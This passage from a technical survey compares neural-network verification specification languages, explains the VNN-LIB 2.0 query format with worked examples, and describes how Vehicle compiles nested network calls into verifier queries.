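NESAL needs a separate trained network, or at least a separate output, for each concept in a property. In Conspec, the language of Mangal and colleagues, CLIP covers all the concepts, so a user introduces a new one by writing its name. Their comparison for trucks then becomes part of a property:

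if the classifier answers "truck", the image shows "wheels" more strongly than "wings"

The part of the formula about "truck" refers to the classifier, and the comparison of "wheels" and "wings" refers to the vision-language model. The formula doesn't name or call either network, and both are fixed in advance. A property therefore always involves two networks, and the user can't add a third, apply either one to a second image, or feed the output of one to the other.

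The property compares two concepts because "has wheels" on its own would need a threshold for how strong a match counts, and CLIP's scores have no natural zero. Comparing two concepts on the same image avoids choosing a threshold. It also weakens the property, since an image of a truck without visible wheels can satisfy it as long as "has wings" scores even lower.

An answer is either a proof that holds only within one small box of internal vectors or a success rate on test photographs. The success rate is a statistical estimate that applies only to images like those photographs.

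In some languages, the property itself can include a statistical tolerance. In their 2022 survey of alternatives, Daggitt and colleagues describe Socrates, which lets users ask whether at most 10% of inputs violate a requirement. Its specifications are JSON files that mainly cover forms of robustness. They must also restate the network's internal structure, which, as Shriver and colleagues observe, means storing a large network again for every property.

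### The languages side by side

The table's test cases are the stop-sign rule, monotonicity, and the encoder followed by a decoder. "Proof" in the last column means that the language's tools can return a proof, though any verifier may run out of time.

| Language | How a formula reaches a network | Two networks on one input | One network on two unknown inputs | One output into another network | Kind of answer |
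|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESAL | assignment, `y ← f(x)` | yes | yes | through an added equation | proof or counterexample |
| Vehicle | function call, `f x` | yes | yes | yes, nested calls | proof or counterexample |
| DL2 | function call, `F(x)` | yes | yes | yes, nested calls | an example, or no conclusion |
| DNNV | function call, `N(x)` | not documented | no | yes, with `compose` | proof or counterexample |
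| CAISAR | operator, `f @@ x` | yes, in certain patterns | not documented | yes, in certain patterns | proof, counterexample or test result |
| Network-defined hyperproperties | position in a fixed chain | through an auxiliary network | yes | yes, by construction | proof or counterexample |
| Conspec | predicate with a fixed meaning | yes, always the same two | no | no | proof within a small box, or a rate on test images |

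## VNN-LIB: from one network per query to several

Most of these languages rely on verifiers that other people have written, and DNNV had to translate its properties separately for each one. VNN-LIB is a common query format for neural network verification, so a tool that writes it can use any verifier that reads it. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti et al., 2023) describes its first version as a combination of two older formats. An ONNX file holds the network, and a text file states the property in the syntax of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general-purpose constraint solvers such as Z3.

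### Version 1.0: one input and one output

Suppose we want to prove that the first controller of the running example, f(x) = x₁ − 0.2, brakes whenever the first pixel is at least 0.3. A version 1.0 query for this reads:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.3))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
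```

The operator comes before its arguments, so `(>= X_0 0.3)` means X_0 ≥ 0.3. Numbering starts at 0, so `X_0` is the first pixel. The verifier looks for values that satisfy every assertion, which here means an image in the region that does not make the controller brake. The controller's output is at least 0.1 throughout the region, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

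The text contains no reference to f. The user passes the ONNX file to the verifier separately, and variable names link the two files. In the convention Roy and colleagues describe, variables beginning with X are elements of the network's input, and those beginning with Y are elements of its output.

This convention limits a query to one network. To add the detector, a user would need names for its input and output, but `X_2` would mean a third pixel of the controller's image and `Y_1` a second output of the controller. SMT-LIB allows variables with other names, such as `Z_0`, but nothing would connect them to a network. The same problem arises for monotonicity, which involves only one network, because the format has no names for a second input to f. People who needed such properties first merged the networks into one ONNX file.

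According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 also had no formal syntax, so verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it. The 2023 description shows how this could happen. Demarchi and colleagues require the variable names to match those in the ONNX file, a different rule from the fixed letters X and Y. They also allow two notations for an element of a multi-dimensional array, either listing all its indices, as in `X_0-1`, or giving it a single running number. They specify row-major order for the running number, which counts along each row, but the formula they print counts down each column. In an array with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is number 1 in row-major order and number 2 by the formula. A tool that followed the formula would put an image's bounds on the wrong pixels.

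Even the meaning of a verifier's answer was unsettled. In the cruise control example, the constraints include the range of permitted accelerations, and the verifier is meant to return "true" if all output conditions hold. Competition files instead describe the forbidden outputs. A verifier built for the competition would therefore return "satisfiable" for a file describing permitted outputs as soon as it found one input with a safe output.

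### What a version 2.0 file declares

*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) presented a draft of version 2.0 in July 2025. Two of Daggitt's Master's students had written it with help from the original team in Italy. After a round of comments, Daggitt announced the finished document on 14 December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025). In May 2026, Roy and colleagues published a paper that sets out the standard's grammar, typing rules and meaning.

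A version 2.0 query has three parts: a version line, one or more network declarations, and a list of assertions. A declaration gives the network a name and lists its inputs and outputs, each with a name, an element type and a shape. Under the grammar of Roy and colleagues, a user could declare a digit classifier like this:

```
(declare-network digits
  (declare-input image float32 [28,28])
  (declare-hidden features float32 [64] "relu_2")
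  (declare-output scores float32 [10]))
```

The type `float32` stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual number format for neural networks. An assertion refers to a single element by giving all its indices, as in `image[5,7]`. A declaration may list several inputs and outputs, so it can describe a network that takes, say, an image and a separate tensor of metadata. Vehicle cannot declare such a network because it allows only one input tensor and one output tensor per network.

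The `declare-hidden` line gives a name to a tensor inside the network, here the output that the ONNX file calls "relu_2". In the running example, a user could name the detector's sum before the ReLU, x₁ + x₂ − 1, this way and set a threshold on it. Hidden tensors also let a user attach one network to the middle of another. Mangal and colleagues, for example, ran their concept detector on a classifier's internal vectors. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user could declare the internal vector as a hidden tensor and assert that it equals the input of a second declared network.

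Assertions may use any declared tensor of any network. They combine comparisons with `and` and `or`, and build each side of a comparison from constants, tensor elements, addition, subtraction and multiplication. The grammar allows the product of two variables, which Vehicle rejects when it compiles a property for a verifier. Verifiers don't have to support the whole language, and the standard defines named subsets that they can support instead. A verifier reports its abilities through a `supports` command, and *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects the answers.

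### The running example in full

The query for "if g fires, f brakes" is now:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input u real [2])
  (declare-output y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (declare-input v real [2])
  (declare-output z real [1]))

(assert (== u[0] v[0]))
(assert (== u[1] v[1]))

(assert (>= u[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= u[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= u[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= u[1] 1.0))

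(assert (> z[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= y[0] 0.0))
```

Parsers may be strict about the punctuation of the version number, so it is safest to copy the first line from an existing benchmark. The element type `real` lets the verifier use exact real numbers, as in the hand calculation.

The first two assertions give both networks the same image, and the next four keep its pixels between 0 and 1. The last two state the negated property, that the detector fires and the controller does not brake. Without the last line, the query would be a vacuity check, which only tests whether any image makes the detector fire.

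Roy and colleagues define what such a query means in two steps. Let N be the list of network declarations, A the list of assertions, and M the ONNX models that the user supplies. An assignment X gives a tensor to each declared input. Running the models on these inputs determines all the outputs and hidden tensors, and the complete table of values is called the environment, Δ(N, M, X). The query is satisfiable if

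∃X: every assertion in A is true in Δ(N, M, X)

and unsatisfiable otherwise.

With the assignment u = (0.1, 1), v = (0.1, 1), the first controller returns y = −0.1 and the detector returns z = 0.1, so all eight assertions are true. The query is therefore satisfiable, and the property fails. With the second controller, no assignment makes all eight assertions true, so the property holds.

In this definition, X contains only the inputs. When NSV encoded a property for Marabou, the outputs and the values of individual neurons were also unknowns. A VNN-LIB 2.0 verifier may still treat them as unknowns internally, but the assignment it returns lists only u and v. Anyone who doubts the answer can run both ONNX files on these vectors and check the eight assertions.

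### Connecting declarations to files

The user says which ONNX file belongs to `f` and which to `g` when starting the verifier, not in the query, much as Vehicle users do with `--network`. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order, so the first declared input is the model's first input, and the names `u` and `y` need not appear in the files. Roy and colleagues chose this so that users don't have to rewrite a query whenever somebody re-exports a model with different internal names.

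The choice also removes a safeguard. In the running example, f and g both take two numbers and return one, so a user who swaps the two files gets no error. The verifier then searches for an image that makes the controller's output positive while the detector's output is at most 0. With the second, safe controller, the image (0.5, 0.2) gives a controller output of 0.2 and a detector output of 0, so the verifier would return a counterexample to a property the user didn't intend to check.

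Matching by order can go wrong inside a single network too. Suppose a network takes the previous and the current camera frame as two inputs of the same shape. If a new export lists them in the opposite order, the query still passes every type check, but each constraint now applies to the wrong frame.

Hidden tensors are an exception because their declarations use a name from inside the ONNX file. If exporting the model again changes that name, the user has to update the query.

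### The same model, or the same graph

Monotonicity calls one network twice, and version 2.0 expresses this with two declarations. For a network h with three inputs, the query would contain:

```
(declare-network h
  (declare-input a real [3])
  (declare-output p real [1]))

(declare-network h_copy
  (equal-to h)
  (declare-input b real [3])
  (declare-output q real [1]))

(assert (<= a[0] b[0]))
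(assert (<= a[1] b[1]))
(assert (<= a[2] b[2]))
(assert (> p[0] q[0]))
```

together with the ranges of the inputs. A solution is a pair of inputs for which the larger one gives the smaller output. The equivalent example in the paper calls its second network `f-copy`, but the paper's own grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, so a parser that follows the grammar has to reject it.

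The line `(equal-to h)` requires both names to refer to the same model file. Two different files that compute the same function don't count. A related statement, `isomorphic-to`, is for models that have the same graph of operations but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The typing rules for the two differ:

| | `equal-to` | `isomorphic-to` |
|---|---|---|
| Models | the same file | the same graph, weights may differ |
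| Shapes of inputs and outputs | must match | must match |
| Element types of inputs and outputs | must match | may differ |
| Hidden tensors | any that both declare must match | no condition |

Neither statement may refer to a declaration that itself contains such a statement. If a property calls h three times, the second and third declarations must both refer to the first. This rule prevents circular references. It does not reduce expressiveness, because two networks that are each equal to h are also equal to each other.

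If the user supplies the right files, leaving out `equal-to` does not change the answer. Including it helps catch mistakes, since a verifier should refuse the query if the user accidentally supplies an older version of h for `h_copy`. It also lets the verifier reuse some results about one copy for the other. Most verifiers start a proof by computing lower and upper bounds for each neuron. If a and b range over the same box, the bounds for the first copy are valid for the second, so the verifier can compute them once. If the boxes differ, the verifier can safely share only bounds computed for a box that contains both.

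Roy and colleagues make the same argument for isomorphic networks, where it is weaker. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, and after retraining it computes max(0, 1.1x). The old neuron's upper bound of 1 is wrong for the new one, which can reach 1.1. But the verifier can use the pairing of the neurons. If both receive the same x, their outputs differ by 0.1x, at most 0.1, whereas the separate bounds allow a difference of 1.1. This is a large gain for equivalence properties, but the verifier needs an algorithm designed to track differences. Roy and colleagues promise drastic improvements in efficiency from both statements but report no measurements.

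### Network theories

An SMT-LIB file contains the entire problem, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on what the accompanying ONNX models compute. ONNX has no formal semantics, though a working group has been developing one for a subset of ONNX since 2024. According to Roy and colleagues, the group had announced no release date as of 2026. New versions of ONNX also keep appearing, so a standard tied to one version would soon be out of date.

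Their solution is to list what VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format and to leave the details to whoever describes that format. They call such a description a network theory. It has to supply:

- the element types, such as `float32` and `int32`, and the set of values that belongs to each;
- the tensors and models, with rules for deciding whether they have a given type;
- names for the tensors inside a model;
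- a rule for deciding whether two models are isomorphic;
- the function by which a model computes each of its final and internal tensors;
- the arithmetic operations and comparisons for its numbers.

The grammar, typing rules and semantics of VNN-LIB refer only to this list. ONNX defines the operations its models may use in numbered versions called opsets, and in practice each opset has its own network theory. If a later opset adds a floating-point type, the theory changes and VNN-LIB stays the same. The query file doesn't state the opset, because the verifier reads it from the ONNX files. The approach would work equally well for other model formats, such as PyTorch's.

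This makes the meaning of a query precise once a network theory is given, but ONNX still lacks the formal semantics that a complete theory would need. Two verifiers can therefore agree on every rule of VNN-LIB and still disagree about a query, for example because they add numbers in different orders. Near 10⁸, neighbouring `float32` numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸ and (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. To determine a layer's output exactly, the theory must specify the order in which the layer adds its inputs.

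### The type `real`

Many verifiers calculate as if networks worked with exact real numbers. Their proofs therefore apply to an idealised network, and the version that runs on a computer may behave differently. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so they let users permit a verifier to treat the models as functions on the real numbers by giving every declaration in a query file the element type `real`. A query cannot mix `real` with other types.

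Suppose, for example, that a network adds 10⁸ to its input and then subtracts 10⁸. Over the real numbers it returns its input unchanged, so a verifier can prove that any input between 1 and 2 gives an output of at least 1. In `float32` the network returns 0 for every such input. Hardly any trained network contains constants like these, but a large network performs millions of additions, each with a small rounding error, and these errors can cause a property that holds by a narrow margin over the real numbers to fail.

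A user can check a counterexample to a `real` query by rounding it to numbers the deployed networks accept and then running the networks on it, but cannot check a proof this way.

`real` is also a network theory, which Roy and colleagues construct from an existing one. It has a single element type and keeps the original theory's models, but interprets them as functions on real numbers. A model fits a declaration if the shapes match, whatever element types the ONNX file uses. A `real` query can therefore relate the inputs of a 16-bit network and a 32-bit network, which a floating-point query cannot do.

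### A machine-checked definition

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, the theorem prover to which Vehicle first exported its properties. Agda accepts a definition of meaning only if it covers every form the syntax allows and its types fit together, which rules out gaps and ambiguities that a reader of the prose version could miss. The archived code, *VNNLIB 2.0*, dates from April 2026.

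The Agda version can serve as a starting point for proofs about other programs, such as a proof that a compiler's queries mean the same as its input specification. It proves nothing about existing verifiers. It also can't catch errors in the paper's printed examples, such as the hyphen in `f-copy`, because Agda checks only the code.

There are ordinary parsers for everyday use. Daggitt reports that they run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. *VNN-LIB Python* describes the Python package, whose version numbers don't match the VNN-LIB versions it reads. Releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0, and anyone who needs VNN-LIB 1.0 has to install release 0.0.1. The package can also convert a query to the format of earlier competitions.

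### Sharing an input

The stop-sign rule needs two networks that take the same image as input. Version 2.0 has no direct way to declare this, because every input belongs to the declaration of one network. The user has to declare two inputs and assert that they are equal, one element at a time, since an assertion can't compare whole tensors. This takes two lines for the two pixels of the running example and 3 · 224 · 224 = 150,528 lines for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

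File length is the smaller problem. At about 42 characters a line, the equalities take up about 6 megabytes, and the bounds on the pixels already require 301,056 assertions, two for each value. A program will normally write these lines, and a fast parser can read them.

The verifier then has to detect from 150,528 separate equality constraints that both networks receive the same image. A verifier that passes a box of inputs through each network and ignores the equalities could not prove the property even for the safe second controller. A careful implementation can scan the assertions for this pattern and replace the two inputs with one. The standard makes it easy to declare that two networks share their weights, but it has no declaration for a shared input, which would be more useful for a detector and a controller.

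Read literally, the printed rules do not forbid two networks from each declaring an input called `u`. Since an assignment gives one tensor to each name, both networks would then receive the same image without any equalities. Roy and colleagues do not mention this use, and a parser may well reject the duplicate name, so relying on it is risky.

Writing the equalities out has one advantage, which is that they can express more than equality. If the detector expects pixels from −1 to 1 and the controller pixels from 0 to 1, the user replaces the first equality with

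```
(assert (== v[0] (- (* 2.0 u[0]) 1.0)))
```

and does the same for the other pixels. This is the conversion that `forDetector` performed in Vehicle.

### Feeding one network into another

Nested calls such as `decode (encode x)` have no counterpart in VNN-LIB. The user declares both networks and asserts that the output of one equals the input of the other:

```
(declare-network encode
  (declare-input x real [784])
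  (declare-output c real [16]))

(declare-network decode
  (declare-input d real [16])
  (declare-output r real [784]))

(assert (== c[0] d[0]))
(assert (== c[1] d[1]))
```

and so on up to `c[15]` and `d[15]`. The method is the same as in NESAL. An equation has no direction, so a query can even connect two networks in a loop, for instance to ask whether some x satisfies g(f(x)) = x.

A query's definition treats `d` as an input, so a satisfying assignment must include a value for it. In a floating-point query, this value must equal the encoder's output exactly. If a verifier's approximate calculation gives d[0] = 0.3 and the encoder returns 0.3000001, the equality assertion is false and the assignment is not a solution, even though x may be a valid counterexample. The verifier can repair this by running the encoder on x, copying the result into `d`, and rechecking the remaining assertions.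 Two networks that take the same image as input don't cause this problem, because the verifier can copy the image.

### Matching types and versions

Both sides of a comparison must have the same element type. Suppose the controller runs on a small chip and takes 16-bit numbers, while the detector takes 32-bit numbers. Then `(== u[0] v[0])` is not well typed, and the stop-sign rule can't be written as a floating-point query. The standard does not currently permit converting 16-bit numbers to 32 bits, although the conversion never changes a number's value and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it would be sound.

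The rule also affects the comparison of a network with a copy whose weights have been rounded, a use for which the paper recommends `isomorphic-to`. The two declarations may have different element types, but no assertion can compare their outputs if the output types differ. The comparison works if the copy keeps the original input and output types and rounds only internally. Such a copy may contain extra operations that convert between number formats, in which case the network theory would determine whether the two models still count as isomorphic.

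A user can get around the restriction by declaring everything as `real`, but the proof may then not hold for the deployed networks. If a network takes whole numbers from 0 to 255, as cameras produce them, the `real` interpretation also allows pixel values such as 17.3, so some counterexamples will be images that no camera could have recorded. The user can instead export one of the networks again with a different type, but the proof then covers the re-exported network rather than the deployed one.

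Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a comparison without variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, has no type and is not allowed. People rarely write such comparisons, but a program that generates queries may produce them and has to simplify them away.

All the ONNX files for one query must also use the same opset, and a verifier that receives a mixture should report an error. This is especially awkward for specification networks, because Xie and colleagues hope that regulators will publish reference detectors for manufacturers to use over many years. A manufacturer who exports a new controller will probably use a newer opset than the regulator did, and will then have to convert one of the files. If the manufacturer converts the detector, the proof no longer refers to the file that the regulator approved. The restriction may not last, since Roy and colleagues mention discussions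 about accepting different opsets when they are backwards compatible.

### Missing logic

The grammar has no "not" or "implies". For real numbers this is only an inconvenience, because every comparison has an opposite. For example, the negation of y > 0 is y ≤ 0, which the query for the running example already uses.

Floating-point numbers need more care. They include a special value called NaN, "not a number", which results from calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Under the usual rules for floating-point arithmetic, every comparison with NaN is false except `!=`. A controller that returns NaN violates the requirement y > 0, but it does not satisfy y ≤ 0 either, so the query would miss it. The user can close the gap by asserting

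```
(assert (or (<= y[0] 0.0) (!= y[0] y[0])))
```

since NaN is the only value that differs from itself.

VNN-LIB also lacks quantifiers, except for the "there exists" in the definition of a query, which covers all the declared inputs at once. Like a NESAL triple, a single query therefore can't mix "for all" with "there exists".

The grammar also has no way to declare user variables, so the query writer has to restate the requirement in terms of the networks' inputs, outputs and hidden tensors.

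## Compiling nested network calls into VNN-LIB queries

Restating a requirement in network variables is easy when the user's variable goes straight into a network, as in the stop-sign rule. It takes algebra when the formula transforms the variable first. In the February 2026 version of their compilation paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe an algorithm, which they have implemented in Vehicle, that does this algebra automatically for formulas with any number of network calls.

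### Solving for the user variables

Their opening example has one network f, which takes two numbers and returns one:

```
exists (a : Tensor Real [2]) .
  a[0] > 0 and a[1] > 0 and f([a[0] + a[1], a[0] - a[1]]) > 0
```

The paper's `a[0]` is `a ! 0` in Vehicle's syntax. The vector `a` is a user variable with two elements, and f takes their sum and difference as input.

For a general-purpose solver such as Z3, the translation is mechanical. An SMT-LIB file may declare any number of variables, so it can contain a₀ and a₁ as well as the network's inputs x₀ and x₁, together with the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. VNN-LIB deliberately has no place for a₀ and a₁. Most verifiers that scale to larger networks rely on abstract interpretation, which works layer by layer, and a₀ and a₁ belong to no layer. The compiler therefore has to solve the two equations for the user variables:

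a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁)  and  a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁)

It then puts the right-hand sides in place of a₀ and a₁. Without its version line, and with a misplaced bracket in the paper corrected, the query is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real []))

(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ x[0] x[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- x[0] x[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> y 0.0))
```

If a verifier returns x = (3, 1), the same two equations give a = (2, 1), which is the answer in the user's terms.

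Two equations are easy to solve, but images produce far more. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, can take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. That cube is about 480 million for a digit image of 784 pixels and over 3 quadrillion for a colour image of 224 by 224. Vehicle's developers met this problem early on. According to their notes for version 0.2.0, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, the time to compile a robustness property fell from "~50 years" to 1.5 seconds per digit image. The 50-year figure must be an extrapolation.

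### From a property to a query

The running example shows the main steps. In Vehicle the property was

```
forall x . validImage x and g x ! 0 > 0 => f x ! 0 > 0
```

The compiler first negates the property. It pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons, and there it reverses them:

```
exists x . validImage x and g x ! 0 > 0 and f x ! 0 <= 0
```

It also records the negation, which it needs later to interpret the verifier's answer.

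Next the compiler removes the network calls. For each call it creates two fresh variables, one for the input and one for the output. The output variable replaces the call in the formula, and the compiler notes an equation between the input variable and the call's argument. With the same names as in the hand-written query, u and y for the controller and v and z for the detector, the result is

```
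u == x and v == x and validImage x and z[0] > 0 and y[0] <= 0
```

Daggitt and colleagues call this intermediate form a proto-query. It still contains the user variable x. The compiler searches for an equation that determines x, finds u == x, and replaces x with u everywhere. This leaves v == u, the bounds on u and the two conditions on the outputs. These are the eight assertions of the hand-written query when written out element by element.

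The retrained detector, which takes pixels from −1 to 1, needs no extra step. Its argument is `forDetector x`, so the noted equation is v == 2x − 1, which the substitution turns into v == 2u − 1. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing system, uses this kind of scaling in practice. Its specification defines a normalised network as the raw network composed with the input scaling, and states every property in clinical units.

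The equation `u == x` lets the compiler eliminate a whole image in one substitution, however many pixels it has. The opening example has no such equation because its argument, `[a[0] + a[1], a[0] - a[1]]`, is built from separate parts. To handle both cases, the compiler gives every tensor one variable for the whole tensor, one for each row and one for each element. A 2-by-2 tensor has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 variables, and a 28-by-28 image has 813. The compiler tries to solve for the whole tensor first, then for its rows, and only then for single elements.

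In the opening example, the compiler has to solve for both a₀ and a₁. It first rewrites x₀ = a₀ + a₁ as a₀ = x₀ − a₁. Substituting this into the other equation gives x₁ = x₀ − 2a₁, which determines a₁.

### One network inside another

The paper has no worked example of a nested call such as g(f(x)), but its pseudocode determines what happens. Take the condition g(f(x)) > 0, where g returns a single number:

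1. The compiler starts with the outer call. It creates v and z for g, replaces the call with z, and notes the equation v == f(x).
2. This equation contains a network call itself, so the compiler processes it like the rest of the formula. It creates u and y for f, turns the equation into v == y, and notes u == x.
3. The equation u == x contains no calls, so the process stops.

After u replaces x, the query consists of z > 0, v == y and the property's constraints on u. The equation v == y connects the output of f to the input of g, as a person would write it by hand in VNN-LIB. Each further level of nesting takes one more round.

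The method works for any argument that the language can express. For g(2·f(x) − 1), the link becomes v == 2y − 1. If the argument is the sum of two networks' outputs, the link equates v with that sum. The compiler doesn't need to solve any of these equations, because all their variables are already network variables.

### Merging calls with equal inputs

Formulas often call a network repeatedly on the same input. To say that f classifies an image x as a 7, a user compares `f x ! 7` with each of the nine other scores, which takes 18 calls when written out, two in each comparison. If each call kept its own variables, the verifier would analyse 18 copies of f, and every extra copy can multiply the number of ReLU cases. Before writing the query, the compiler merges calls to the same network whose inputs must be equal.

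Comparing the text of the arguments would not be enough, because their equality may follow from other parts of the formula. Daggitt and colleagues constructed an example with four calls to show this. The network f takes a 2-by-2 tensor and returns one number, and u, v and w are now user variables:

```
exists (u v w : Tensor [2,2]) .
  0 <= f(u) and f(v) <= 1 and
  0 <= f([w[0], w[1]]) and
  f([w[0], [u[1][0], v[1][1]]]) <= 1 and
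  u == v and u[0] == w[0]
```

Here `w[0]` is the top row of w, and `u[1][0]` is the left element in the bottom row of u. The compiler names the inputs of the four calls `x1` to `x4` and their outputs `y1` to `y4`, and produces the proto-query

```
x1 == u and x2 == v and
x3[0] == w[0] and x3[1] == w[1] and
x4[0] == w[0] and x4[1][0] == u[1][0] and x4[1][1] == v[1][1] and
0 <= y1 and y2 <= 1 and 0 <= y3 and y4 <= 1 and
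u == v and u[0] == w[0]
```

It eliminates w first. No equation determines w as a whole, so it solves for the two rows. It can then eliminate v and u in one substitution each. With an index corrected that the paper misprints, this leaves

```
x1 == x2 and x1[0] == x3[0] and x4[0] == x3[0] and
x4[1][0] == x1[1][0] and x4[1][1] == x2[1][1] and
0 <= y1 and y2 <= 1 and 0 <= y3 and y4 <= 1
```

The inputs `x1` and `x2` are directly set equal. Several equations together make `x4` equal to `x1`. The top row of `x4` equals that of `x3`, which equals that of `x1`. The bottom row of `x4` takes its left element from `x1` and its right element from `x2`, which equals `x1`. Only `x3` can differ, because nothing constrains its bottom row.

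To find such equalities, the compiler treats the inputs as points in a graph and the equations as links between them. It builds one graph for the whole tensors, one for each row and one for each element. Two inputs are equal if a chain of links connects them, or if they are equal in every part one level down. In the example, the compiler replaces `x2` and `x4` with `x1`, and `y2` and `y4` with `y1`. Two applications of f remain, with the conditions

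0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ y3,  x1[0,0] = x3[0,0],  x1[0,1] = x3[0,1]

This search can miss equalities. For example, u ≤ v and v ≤ u together imply u = v, but the graph has no equation linking them. A missed merge only makes solving slower, whereas a wrong merge could change the answer. An equation inside one branch of an "or" can't justify a merge in the other branch, and the pseudocode doesn't explain how the compiler keeps the branches separate.

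Monotonicity always keeps both applications, since its two inputs differ. VNN-LIB 2.0 has the `equal-to` statement for such properties, but the compilation paper targets a part of the grammar that omits it. The final query in the four-call example declares two networks, `f1` and `f2`, without indicating that they are the same. The answer is still correct if the verifier receives the same ONNX file for both, but a verifier that relies on `equal-to` can't share bounds between the copies or reject a wrong file. This omission is surprising, because a footnote in the same paper criticises merged ONNX files for preventing verifiers from sharing information between copies.

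Vehicle itself may do better than the printed output, but its documentation doesn't settle the question. The manual lists `VNNLibQueries` as an output format without mentioning `equal-to`, and the release notes don't mention it either. The newest release that Ecosyste.ms lists, version 0.19.0, dates from about August 2025, four months before Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0. Users can check their own installation, because according to Vehicle's manual the compiler prints its queries if the command names no output folder:

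```
vehicle compile queries \
  --format VNNLibQueries \
  --specification monotone.vcl \
  --network h:estimator.onnx
```

### Trees of queries

One property can require several queries, so the compiler also builds a tree to record how their answers combine. Each "and" or "or" outside the quantifiers becomes a branching point, and each quantified statement becomes a leaf with a list of queries. For a "there exists" statement, the leaf is true if at least one of its queries is satisfiable. For a "for all" statement, the compiler negates the formula, so the leaf is true only if every query is unsatisfiable.

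Suppose a user joins the stop-sign rule and its vacuity check into one property, `brakes and detectorFires`. The tree has an "and" at the top and two leaves. With the second controller, the query for `brakes` is unsatisfiable and the query for `detectorFires` is satisfiable, so both leaves are true and the property holds. With the first controller, both queries are satisfiable, so `brakes` is false and the property fails. Vehicle saves the information for this calculation in a `.vcl-plan` file next to the queries.

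A leaf needs several queries when a user variable has different solutions in different parts of the formula. Take the condition

```
exists a . f(if a > 0 then a else 2 * a) > 0
```

where f takes a single number x. The compiler turns the "if" into two alternatives: either a > 0 and x = a, or a ≤ 0 and x = 2a. The first gives a = x and the second a = x/2, so no single substitution works. The leaf gets one query for positive x and another for x ≤ 0.

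If the alternatives have the same solution, the compiler can join them into a single query with `or`. For example, the encoder–decoder property can fail in 1,568 ways, but x equals the encoder's input in all of them, so the rule in the paper's appendix combines them into one query. Without this rule, the number of queries can grow quickly, because joining two lists of queries with "and" pairs every query in one with every query in the other. Ten conditions with two alternatives each would give 1,024 queries.

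### What the compiler rejects

The ban on mixing "for all" with "there exists" comes from the verifiers. One claim the manual forbids is that f can produce every output, `forall y . exists x . f x == y`. A counterexample would be a value y that f never produces. A verifier could try a candidate y, but it would have to prove that no x gives that output, and there are infinitely many candidates, each needing a separate proof. When the compiler negates the claim, it gets "there exists y such that for all x, f x != y", finds a "for all" inside a "there exists", and stops with an error.

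The pseudocode applies this test strictly, rejecting any "for all" inside a "there exists", even one that doesn't mention the outer variable. In "there exists x such that f(x) > 0 and, for all z, g(z) > 0", the part about z doesn't depend on x, so a user can move it outside the "there exists" without changing the meaning. The formula then compiles.

Users can also get around the ban by using a finite collection. They cannot verify that a generator can come close to every realistic image, but they can check the same claim for 10,000 test images. Vehicle expands this claim into 10,000 ordinary queries, one per image, each satisfied if some input z brings the generator's output close to that image. The results apply only to images in the dataset.

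The compiler also fails when it can't recover a user variable from the network inputs. Daggitt and colleagues leave the choice of equation solver open, and that choice determines which transformations the compiler accepts. A solver for linear equations handles shifting and scaling. One that also handles squares could solve x = a² as a = √x or a = −√x, and the compiler would write a query for each solution, but Vehicle's linearity rule excludes this.

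A linear transformation can fail too, if it discards information. Suppose the detector works at half the controller's resolution, so that each of its pixels is the average of four pixels of the camera image x. The stop-sign rule compiles, because the controller receives the full image and the equation u == x determines every pixel. Now take the vacuity check, which involves only the detector:

```
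exists x . validImage x and g (shrink x) ! 0 > 0
```

For one pixel of the small image, the compiler has the equation v₀ = (x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4. It can solve this for x₀, but the published algorithm then stops with an error because no equation remains for x₁. The user can avoid the problem by stating the check directly for small images, which gives the same result because every small image with pixels between 0 and 1 is the average of some large one.

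A compiler could handle more of these cases without the user's help by using Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables that occur only in linear inequalities. For example, it turns "some a₁ satisfies 0 < a₁ < x₀" into x₀ > 0. The published algorithm does not include it, perhaps because it can produce a very large number of inequalities.

### Compilation times

Daggitt and colleagues timed Vehicle's compilation of three specifications on a laptop processor, averaging ten runs and subtracting the time for type-checking. The ten ACAS Xu properties for aircraft collision avoidance compiled to 42 queries in 0.470 ± 0.013 seconds. For the local robustness and monotonicity specifications, compilation time grew linearly as the number of network inputs increased from 100 to 6,000. No compiler could achieve a better growth rate, because the number of assertions in the query also grows linearly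 with the number of inputs.

Compilation is much slower in the worst case, where the compiler has to solve for every element separately and the equations are dense, meaning that each involves most of the elements. The paper's bound then grows roughly with the square of the number of elements, which comes to about 23 billion steps for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Formulas with many "or"s can add an exponential factor, which the analysis leaves out on the grounds that solving the resulting queries would take even longer.

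An experiment by Daggitt and colleagues supports starting with whole tensors. When they made the compiler split every tensor equation into elements from the start, the time needed for robustness properties quickly became impractical, even for fairly small networks.

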